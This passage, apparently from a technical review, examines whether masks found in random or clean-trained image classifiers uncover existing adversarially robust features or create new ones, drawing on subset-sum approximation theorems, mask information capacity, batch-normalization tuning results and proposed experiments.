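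The argument works because the theorems limit the error on the worst input. A limit on the average error over ordinary images wouldn't be enough, since an attacker looks for inputs on which the copy is bad. The theorem of Pensia and colleagues covers inputs of length up to 1, while a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1 can be as long as $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. But they point out that a smaller η makes up for longer inputs. Dividing η by 55 adds about 4 to the logarithm, which would make the network in the earlier example about a fifth wider.

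We can also choose η so that the subnetwork loses no robustness on a given test set. For each image that the target classifies robustly, the target's margin has a smallest value within the perturbation limit, and that value is above zero. The test set is finite, so we can set η below half of the smallest of these values. The subnetwork then resists every allowed perturbation on at least as many test images as the target does. So if a smaller robust network exists, a wide enough random network contains a robust subnetwork, apart from the small probability $q$ that the random weights are unsuitable.

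Adversarial training has already produced smaller robust networks, so the condition holds for image classifiers like those in the experiments. But the same reasoning applies to target networks that are accurate but fragile, or that mislabel every image, so the random network contains copies of those too.

It is less clear how small η must be in practice. Burkholz copied a heavily pruned ResNet-22 for CIFAR-10, allowing an error of about 0.01 in each weight. To save time, Burkholz drew these errors at random from those measured in the subset-sum experiment. The copy's average clean accuracy was 80.3%, compared with 80.7% for the target. The copy had 1.06 million weights and the target had 31,000. No one attacked either network, and errors too small to matter on clean images could still matter under attack, where margins are usually smaller.

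### What the theorems leave unexplained

Lueker's theorem applies to independent random numbers. Training adjusts all the weights of a network in response to the same images, so they are no longer independent, and the theorems don't cover clean-trained networks. Dependence can greatly reduce the number of different sums. If 15 weights are all equal, for example, their subsets have only 16 different sums instead of 32,768. A clean-trained network may still contain a robust subnetwork, as the experiment by Sehwag and colleagues suggests, but these theorems don't guarantee one.

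These theorems also don't fully cover the random networks in the main experiments. Fu and colleagues mostly used signed constant weights, which take only two values in each layer, and Liu and colleagues used +1 and −1. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, each sum is a multiple of 0.1, and the closest one to 0.37 is 0.4 no matter how many weights there are. Kumar and colleagues summarize two of the separate theorems for two-valued weights. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura's theorem requires $2l$ layers and a width that grows with $1/\eta$. Sreenivasan and colleagues reduced the width to about $d \log^2(dl/\eta)$, but their network has about $l \log(dl/\eta)$ layers, many more than the target.

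Normally and uniformly distributed weights fit the original theorems better, but Fu and colleagues got higher accuracy with signed constant weights. If the search worked by adding weights together to produce precise values, a wide variety of weights should help. The result suggests that the search finds robust subnetworks in some other way.

The sizes don't match well either. Burkholz concludes that a target with about a fifteenth of the random network's width is small enough in practice. For a random ResNet-18 with 11.17 million weights, that means a target with about 1/225 as many, or roughly 50,000. Liu and colleagues adversarially trained a small ResNet-18 with about twice that many weights, and it had only 28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Fu and colleagues' best subnetwork of a random ResNet-18 had 45.75%. Someone might train a better small network, and the construction with $2l$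 layers allows a target with more weights, though only half as many layers. Still, the subnetworks found in experiments seem considerably better than the theorems guarantee.

The theorems also depend on being able to remove individual weights. If a mask can only remove whole units, the width needed grows with $1/\eta$ instead of $\log(1/\eta)$, as Ferré and colleagues proved for a single target unit. In a deep network, errors build up from layer to layer, so $\eta$ has to shrink as the target gets wider and deeper, and the required width soon becomes impractical.

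Finally, proving that a good mask exists doesn't provide a practical way to find it. The construction starts from a known target network, so using it to obtain a robust subnetwork would require training a robust network first. Malach and colleagues showed that, without a target, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every data distribution, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

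This is a worst-case result, and image data may be much easier. In *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Natale, Ferré and colleagues (2024) note that searches such as edge-popup often succeed, although no one has proved that they will. Christopherson and colleagues likewise regard finding the subnetwork as the main remaining difficulty. They proved that their double-scoring method can represent every possible mask, but stress that gradient descent on the scores may not reach the right one. The theorems therefore explain how adversarial mask searches can succeed, but the evidence that these searches do succeed is experimental.

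### How much information a mask can hold

The subset-sum argument works because there are so many masks to choose from. If a mask keeps $k$ of $N$ weights, the number of possible masks is close to $2^{N H_2(k/N)}$, where

$$H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the binary entropy. It equals 1 when half the weights remain and falls towards zero as the share approaches 0% or 100%. Choosing one mask can therefore record at most $N H_2(k/N)$ bits of information.

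Fu and colleagues kept 20% of the 11.17 million weights in a ResNet-18. Since $H_2(0.2)$ is 0.72, their mask can hold about 8 million bits, or 1 MB. Sehwag and colleagues kept half of the 15.3 million weights in VGG-16, so their mask can hold about 15 million bits. Requiring every layer to keep the same share of its weights barely changes these figures.

Each CIFAR-10 label is one of ten classes and so carries $\log_2 10$, or 3.3, bits, which comes to about 166,000 bits for all 50,000 training labels. The VGG-16 mask could hold about 90 times that much, and the ResNet-18 mask nearly 50 times. Even at 99% sparsity, where $H_2$ is only 0.08, a mask for Liu and colleagues' ResNet-34 could hold up to 1.7 million bits, ten times as much as the labels. The masks thus have ample room for all the information in the labels, which matters for deciding whether the robustness came from the network or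 from the search.

The number of masks also limits what a random network can copy. To copy every target of a certain size, the network needs at least as many masks as there are clearly different targets. Natale and colleagues used this to show that the number of weights a random network needs to copy a given class of targets grows roughly in proportion to $1/H_2(k/N)$. A subnetwork that keeps 1% of the weights therefore needs a random network about 12 times as large as one that keeps 50%. This may partly explain why very sparse subnetworks did better when they came from larger random networks.

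These numbers are upper limits on the information in a mask, not measures of what a search has learned. A mask that selects a random 20% of the weights also takes about 8 million bits to write down, yet it contains no information about images. Even after a real search, part of the mask still reflects the random starting scores, and other parts make no difference to the output. For example, in Liu and colleagues' ResNet-34, any weights that take input from an emptied channel could be kept or removed without changing what the network distinguishes. The limit is even higher for trained weights. At the usual 32 bits each, the weights of a ResNet-18 take up 357 million bits, but that doesn't mean training taught the network that much about its images.

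## Does finding a robust subnetwork show that the network already had robust features?

One striking result supports the claim that clean training leaves robust features in a network beside the non-robust ones (coexistence, for short). Sehwag and colleagues took a clean-trained VGG-16 with 0% robust accuracy under PGD and removed half of its weights without changing the others. The remaining subnetwork had 43.5% robust accuracy. Adversarial training can build a new feature by changing any weight, but a mask can only keep or remove the weights that clean training produced. A natural interpretation is therefore that the kept weights were already computing something robust and that the removed weights outweighed it.

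The experiment shows only that deletion can produce a robust classifier. It doesn't automatically follow that robust and non-robust features coexisted in the dense network, which is a claim about what its units computed before the deletion. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, nevertheless cite the result as a sign that robust features lie hidden among "fragile" ones, their word for non-robust.

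### Random networks give better subnetworks

Finding a robust subnetwork isn't by itself evidence that the network learned robust features, because searches also find robust subnetworks in random networks, which haven't learned any features. If clean training added robust features, the search should do better in a clean-trained network than in a random one, but Fu and colleagues found the opposite at equal remaining ratios. Sehwag and colleagues' 43.5% would be evidence of learned robust features only if it were higher than the result of the same search in a comparable random VGG-16, and they didn't report that comparison.

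However, a network can have robust features and still give poor results when searched for robust subnetworks. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 presumably computes robust features of photographs. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) concludes that the robustness of such networks comes mainly from their deep features, because it survives retraining of the final layers on clean images. Yet when Fu and colleagues took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, gave it a new last layer and searched it for CIFAR-100 subnetworks, the results were worse than for a random network. So the lower ranking of clean-trained networks doesn't show that they lack robust features. Other properties, such as the spread of weight magnitudes, may also affect the search.

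A better reply comes from an experiment in which the ranking reverses. Walter and colleagues used batch normalization, which rescales each channel. For a channel value $z$ it computes

$$m z + b, \qquad m = \frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}}, \qquad b = \beta - m\mu,$$

where μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and $c$ is a small constant. They took a clean-trained ResNet-20, froze everything except γ and β, and adversarially trained these two sets of numbers, which make up 0.15% of the network's parameters. The means and variances also adapted to the adversarial images. Training can switch a channel off by moving its γ to zero, so the procedure works a little like a soft mask over whole channels.

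As a baseline, they did the same in a network with random weights. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 on the first 1,000 test images.

| Starting weights | Adversarial training of | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | Nothing | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Clean-trained | γ and β only | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| Random | γ and β only | 56.7% | 2.0% |
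| Random | All weights | 82.3% | 41.6% |

Walter and colleagues conclude that a clean-trained network has some robust features among its fragile ones, and that full adversarial training learns additional robust features, which would explain the remaining 12-point gap.

The random baseline is a little odd because the network's clean accuracy was lower when γ and β were trained on clean images (53.9%) than when they were trained adversarially (56.7%). Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, so perhaps the adversarial run failed to learn any resistance to the attack. The clean run may also have used stronger random changes to the training images, which would make its task harder. ResNet-20 is fairly small, too, and larger random networks give better subnetworks. Repeated runs on a bigger network would make the 2.0% more convincing.

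Both rankings can be right. A search that can remove single weights can assemble useful features from random weights, and equal magnitudes may make that easier. But a search that can only adjust whole channels is limited to the features those channels already compute, and these seem to be much more useful in a clean-trained network than in a random one.

### How much the mask itself contributes

The mask for VGG-16 can hold about 15 million bits, roughly 90 times the information in the CIFAR-10 training labels, and the search fits it to labelled adversarial examples. This looks like training that adjusts the mask instead of the weights. Arora and Teuscher say searches such as edge-popup are designed to learn good task performance immediately, and Fu and colleagues themselves suggest that training a network's architecture can complement training its weights.

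Suppose someone swapped the labels "cat" and "dog", searched the clean-trained VGG-16 again, and found a subnetwork that robustly classifies cats as dogs. We would not conclude that the dense network had already learned to do this. If this search worked about as well as the original one, the 43.5% would be better evidence of the flexibility of masks than of what the network had learned. This outcome is plausible for large random networks, because the approximation theorems guarantee that they contain subnetworks that approximate both bad and good classifiers. Running the experiment on a trained network would take little compute and would be worthwhile.

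The subnetwork was robust on test images that played no part in the search, but this doesn't show whether the search found robust features or created them. Adversarial training also works on new images, and it certainly creates features. The test result does show that the mask can't merely have stored the training labels, and a mask may not use all its capacity.

Reducing the capacity and measuring how much robustness remains is more informative. Walter and colleagues got 29.5% from 0.15% of the parameters, which is the best evidence of this kind. Each of those parameters can take any value, so they can do more than an equal number of mask entries, but they don't change the filters.

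The amount of data a search needs is also evidence, because choosing among a few ready-made features should take far fewer labelled images than assembling new ones. Sehwag and colleagues needed about 5,000 images before their search clearly improved on magnitude pruning, which looks more like assembling features than choosing them. But they tested an adversarially trained network at 99% sparsity, where the mask also has to limit the damage from removing nearly all the weights. The same test on the clean-trained network at 50% sparsity would be more useful, especially alongside one on a randomly initialized network.

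### Do the kept units still compute the same thing?

Deleting a weight from a one-layer network doesn't change what the other weights contribute, but in a deep network, deletions in early layers change the inputs to every later layer. Units may then compute something new even though their remaining weights keep their old values.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. If a unit sums many independent inputs, the correlation between its output before and after masking is $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the share of the sum of squared weights that the mask keeps. If the mask removes half of the weights at random, $s$ is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.71. The correlations multiply from layer to layer, so after VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers the correlation would be only about 0.01. If the weights are normally distributed and the mask instead keeps the half with the largest magnitudes,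 $s$ is 0.93 and the correlation after thirteen layers is about 0.62.

These figures don't account for the network's nonlinear steps or the dependence between channels, so they only illustrate the range. Sehwag and colleagues started their search from the mask that keeps the largest weights. In the heavily pruned networks they examined, the search removed some large weights and kept smaller ones instead. They don't report how far the search moved from the starting mask in the clean-trained network, or how much the units changed.

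*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Siddiqui and Breuel, 2021) provides more direct evidence. They divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six blocks of layers, kept some blocks from a clean-trained network, and reinitialized the others with random weights and trained them adversarially. On CIFAR-10, the result was robust only if the early blocks had received adversarial training. Retraining only the late blocks did not make the network robust, even though training could set their weights to any value. In ResNet-18, the robustness gains levelled off after the first seven layers, and the first layer contributed the most. On ImageNet, the middle blocks mattered more.

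This is evidence against a simple version of coexistence. If the middle layers of a clean-trained network already computed a good set of robust features, newly trained late layers should be able to use those features and ignore the rest, but apparently they can't. A mask that makes such a network robust therefore probably gets much of its effect from changing the early layers, which alters the input to every later layer.

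A defender of coexistence can answer that the robust part may share its units with the fragile part. Once an early unit has added the two, later layers can't separate them, but a mask can remove the fragile inputs before the addition. For example, on the toy data with one strong and many weak numbers, a hidden unit might add $x_1$ to a large multiple of the weak average. This answer is sound, but it weakens the claim. Before masking, the robust part was a term in a sum that no unit computed separately, and the sums in a random network also have terms that a mask can select.

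Siddiqui and Breuel also replaced the weights of single layers in a clean-trained ResNet-50 with random ones. Randomizing an early layer tended to raise robust accuracy without adversarial training, which suggests that the late layers aren't completely fragile. This evidence is weak, though, because clean accuracy usually fell sharply and PGD was the only attack used.

### Masks that keep or remove whole channels

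A channel-wise mask can't remove individual weights from a filter, so it is a better test of whether the network's existing features are robust. It also holds far less information. The convolutional layers of a VGG-16 have 4,224 output channels, so a mask over them holds at most 4,224 bits, about as much as the labels of 1,300 images.

Fu and colleagues found no subnetwork with decent robustness when they applied channel-wise masks to a random network. This makes the random network a useful baseline, because if the same masks did work in a clean-trained network, the robustness would have to come from training. But Fu and colleagues don't report trying them on a clean-trained network, and Sehwag and colleagues report removing whole filters only from an adversarially trained VGG-16. When they removed half of its filters, robust accuracy fell from 51% to 38.0% with their search and to 34.7%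 with magnitude pruning. Removing filters lowers robust accuracy substantially even in a network that certainly has robust features, so a poor result in a clean-trained network wouldn't show that it has none.

The experiment by Walter and colleagues is the closest substitute. Adversarial tuning lowered the multiplier $m$ by 0.177 on average compared with the original network, which they take as a strong sign that the tuning switched off some of the fragile channels. This evidence is indirect, because the average could also fall if some multipliers became negative, which reverses a channel instead of removing it. A simple follow-up would be to set the smallest multipliers to zero, return the others to their original values, and measure how much of the 29.5% remains.

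They also found that updating only the means and variances did not improve robustness. Training γ and β while keeping the old means and variances gave 14.7% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell to 22.9%. The network needed both changes. If a network uses batch normalization, a mask search also shifts the batch means and variances, even though every weight stays fixed, so deletion may not be the only change the search makes.

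### What the features of a clean-trained network contain

Ilyas and colleagues approached the question without masks. They used a trained network to rewrite the CIFAR-10 training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by that network remained useful. For each image $x$, they started from an unrelated image $x_0$ and changed its pixels by gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2,$$

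where $g$ gives the outputs of the network's penultimate layer. The new image $x_r$ gets the label of $x$. They chose $x_0$ without regard to that label, so whatever remains of it is no help in classification.

In one experiment, researchers used an adversarially trained network to make one training set and an ordinary network to make another, then trained a new classifier on each without adversarial training. The classifier trained on the first set had good accuracy on the original test images, both clean and under attack. The one trained on the second set had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness. An ordinary network evidently uses mostly non-robust features.

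The ordinary network may still have had robust features in its penultimate layer. Those features would have passed into the second training set, but ordinary training doesn't favour robust features, so the new classifier could have failed to use them, just as the old one did. Adversarial training on the second set would be a fairer test. If it produced a robust classifier, the ordinary network's features must have carried robust information.

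The images in the second set tend to look more like $x_0$ than like $x$. A small change to an image can't affect a robust unit's output much, so matching many robust units would have required visible changes. This suggests that either the ordinary network has few robust units in its penultimate layer, or the optimization left them unmatched.

Springer and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They made test images in the same way and showed them to an adversarially trained classifier. On CIFAR-10 images made with an ordinary ResNet-50, the robust classifier was right 9.9% of the time, about chance, while an ordinary classifier was right 58.3% of the time. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs of nine kinds of animal, the robust classifier reached 44.1% and the ordinary one 51.9%, where chance is about 11%. The ordinary network's features therefore contained almost nothing that a robust classifier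 could use on CIFAR-10, but quite a lot on ImageNet-9. If coexistence explains robust subnetworks, clean-trained networks should do better relative to random ones on ImageNet-9 than on CIFAR-10, but nearly all the mask searches used CIFAR-10 or a similar dataset.

In their main experiment, Springer and colleagues examined whether robust and non-robust features respond to the same things in an image. They gave each training image a random new label and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that label. Only non-robust features connect these images to their new labels, so a classifier trained on the images should learn only non-robust features. They then tested the classifier on images in which only robust features were useful.

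If robust and non-robust features were unrelated, accuracy should have been at chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. It was 21% to 23%. Because a few robust features might have leaked into the training labels, Springer and colleagues built a control in which robust features pointed to the wrong class and could only lower accuracy. Without some connection, the control should have scored below chance, but it scored slightly above, at 11% to 14%. On ImageNet-9 it reached 22% to 24%. They call this connection entanglement. Many non-robust features seem to respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features detect.

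Entanglement can help a mask search produce robust features even if the dense network has no robust units. For example, if several fragile units each respond to a small part of a cat's face, a mask that changes how the network combines them might produce a new, robust cat detector. Entanglement also means that switching off a fragile unit removes some information about the robust pattern, which may partly explain why clean accuracy fell by about 26 points in Walter and colleagues' work.

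### A comparison with misleading cues

Similar claims about subnetworks appear in research on spurious cues, which predict the label in the training data but have no causal connection with it. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men make up only 1% of the training images, so a network can do well by using gender as a cue. A ResNet-50 with 90% average accuracy classified only 49.7% of images correctly in its worst group.

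Their method first groups the training images by their penultimate-layer outputs, since images that share a cue tend to have similar outputs. It then learns a mask with the weights frozen, using a loss that pulls together images of the same class from different groups and pushes apart images from the same group. Finally, it retrains the subnetwork for a few epochs on a small, balanced set of images. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.7%. Le and colleagues conclude that the dense network contained a subnetwork that uses only the proper features.

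Their own tests of each step, done with ResNet-18, don't quite support that.

| Treatment of the ordinary network | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mask only | 43.7% |
| Mask, then retraining | 89.6% |
| Retraining of all weights, no mask | 78.9% |
| Retraining of the last layer, no mask | 79.5% |
| Mask from the ordinary loss, then retraining | 41.8% |

The mask alone barely changed accuracy on the worst group, so the retraining was essential. The best evidence for coexistence is the 79.5% result, which was obtained without a mask. Retraining the last layer only changes how existing features are weighted, so the features needed to recognize blond men must already have been in the penultimate layer. Le and colleagues cite earlier work by Kirichenko and colleagues that makes the same point. The last row shows that a mask can also destroy such features, since the same retraining worked much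 better without it. Failing to find a robust subnetwork is therefore weak evidence that the original network lacked robust features.

Retraining the top of the network thus works against a misleading cue, but it failed against attacks when Siddiqui and Breuel tried it. One likely reason is that an attacker can target whatever units the last layer switches to, and in a clean-trained network those are probably fragile too. A cue like gender doesn't adapt, so the problem mostly goes away once the last layer stops using the units that respond to it.

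### Why a network with a robust part can still be fooled

A dense network can contain a robust subnetwork and still have no robust accuracy, as the dense VGG-16 did, because an attacker can use all of its weights, including those that the mask removes. In a one-layer network, the output is the sum of the contributions from the kept and removed weights, and the attack succeeds when it shifts the removed weights' contribution by more than the kept weights can compensate for. In a deep network, the removed weights also feed perturbed values into the units that the mask keeps.

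A network with robust features can become fragile when only the weights on those features change. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) took adversarially trained networks, which certainly contain robust features, and refitted only the final linear layer on clean images. Clean accuracy could rise noticeably, but robustness fell by even more. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* found no loss of robustness from retraining the last layers on clean images, so the effect must depend on the details.

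To study networks with a robust early part, Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, joined the early layers of an adversarially trained network to the late layers of a clean-trained one and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. They use "subnetwork" to mean a run of consecutive layers, with no mask.

| Network and dataset | All layers adversarially trained | Last 4 layers clean-trained | Last 12 layers clean-trained |
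|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 39.5% | 32.1% | 16.6% |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 41.7% | 33.9% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 17.4% | 14.7% | 1.2% |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-100, a few fragile layers at the end of a network can remove most of its robustness. The early layers had kept their robustness, because a few epochs of adversarial training on the late layers alone restored the original robust accuracy in every case.

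Their theory calls an early part $F$ semirobust if some function $G$ of its outputs keeps its agreement with the label under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta} y \cdot G(F(x+\delta))\right] \ge \gamma.$$

They prove that the rest of the network is then robust too, provided that each later layer depends strongly enough on the one before it. They measure this dependence by mutual information, which is how much knowing one layer's outputs reduces uncertainty about another's.

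The theorem explains less than it seems to, because one of its assumptions already contains most of the conclusion. It assumes that under every allowed perturbation, each later layer agrees with the label better than the previous layer by at least a fixed amount. In the experiments, mutual information was often as high in the fragile joined networks as in the repaired ones, and Craig and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture everything that matters.

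The definition is still useful because it separates having robust information from using it. When Siddiqui and Breuel retrained the late blocks on top of clean-trained early ones, they were in effect searching for a suitable $G$, and they didn't find a good one. So the early layers of a clean-trained network are probably not very semirobust, whereas the layers that Craig and colleagues transplanted were. The dense VGG-16 may have been fooled because it had few robust features to begin with, rather than because it used them poorly.

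### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several experiments could show whether a mask search uncovers robust features or creates them. For each one, the table lists the result that would support coexistence and what researchers have found so far.

| Experiment | Result that would support coexistence | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|
| Same search in a random network, equal mask size | The clean-trained network does better | The random network did better |
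| Same search after shuffling the trained weights | Shuffling makes the subnetwork less robust | None in the main mask-search papers |
| A low limit on the number of deletions | A few deletions give substantial robustness | None in the main mask-search papers |
| Channel-wise masks | They work in a clean-trained network but not in a random one | They failed in random networks; rescaling channels worked in a clean-trained one |
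| Retraining late layers on frozen early ones | The network becomes robust | It didn't |
| Comparing units before and after masking | Kept units respond as before and were already robust | None in the main mask-search papers |

The comparison with random networks needs a control for weight magnitudes, because these were equal within each random layer but vary within trained layers. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would keep their magnitudes and signs but destroy the learned arrangement. If the shuffled network gave equally robust subnetworks, the arrangement learned in clean training would be irrelevant to the search.

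A natural limit on deletions would be about 14,000 of VGG-16's 15.3 million weights, because a mask that removes that many can hold roughly as much information as the CIFAR-10 training labels. If deleting so few weights raised robust accuracy from zero to, say, 20%, it would be hard to argue that the search had built a new classifier. If accuracy didn't rise, the result would be less informative, because fragile features may be spread over far more weights.

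Checking the units requires only the dense network and a finished mask. The first step is to measure how closely each kept unit's outputs in the subnetwork match its outputs in the dense network on clean images. A close match isn't enough, since the mask may have removed the inputs to a unit that an attacker would use. The second step is therefore to attack each kept unit on its own in the dense network and see whether its output still follows the label. If the kept units already resisted attack there, the search uncovered robust features. If they became robust only after the deletions, the search created those features from weights learned for another purpose during clean training.
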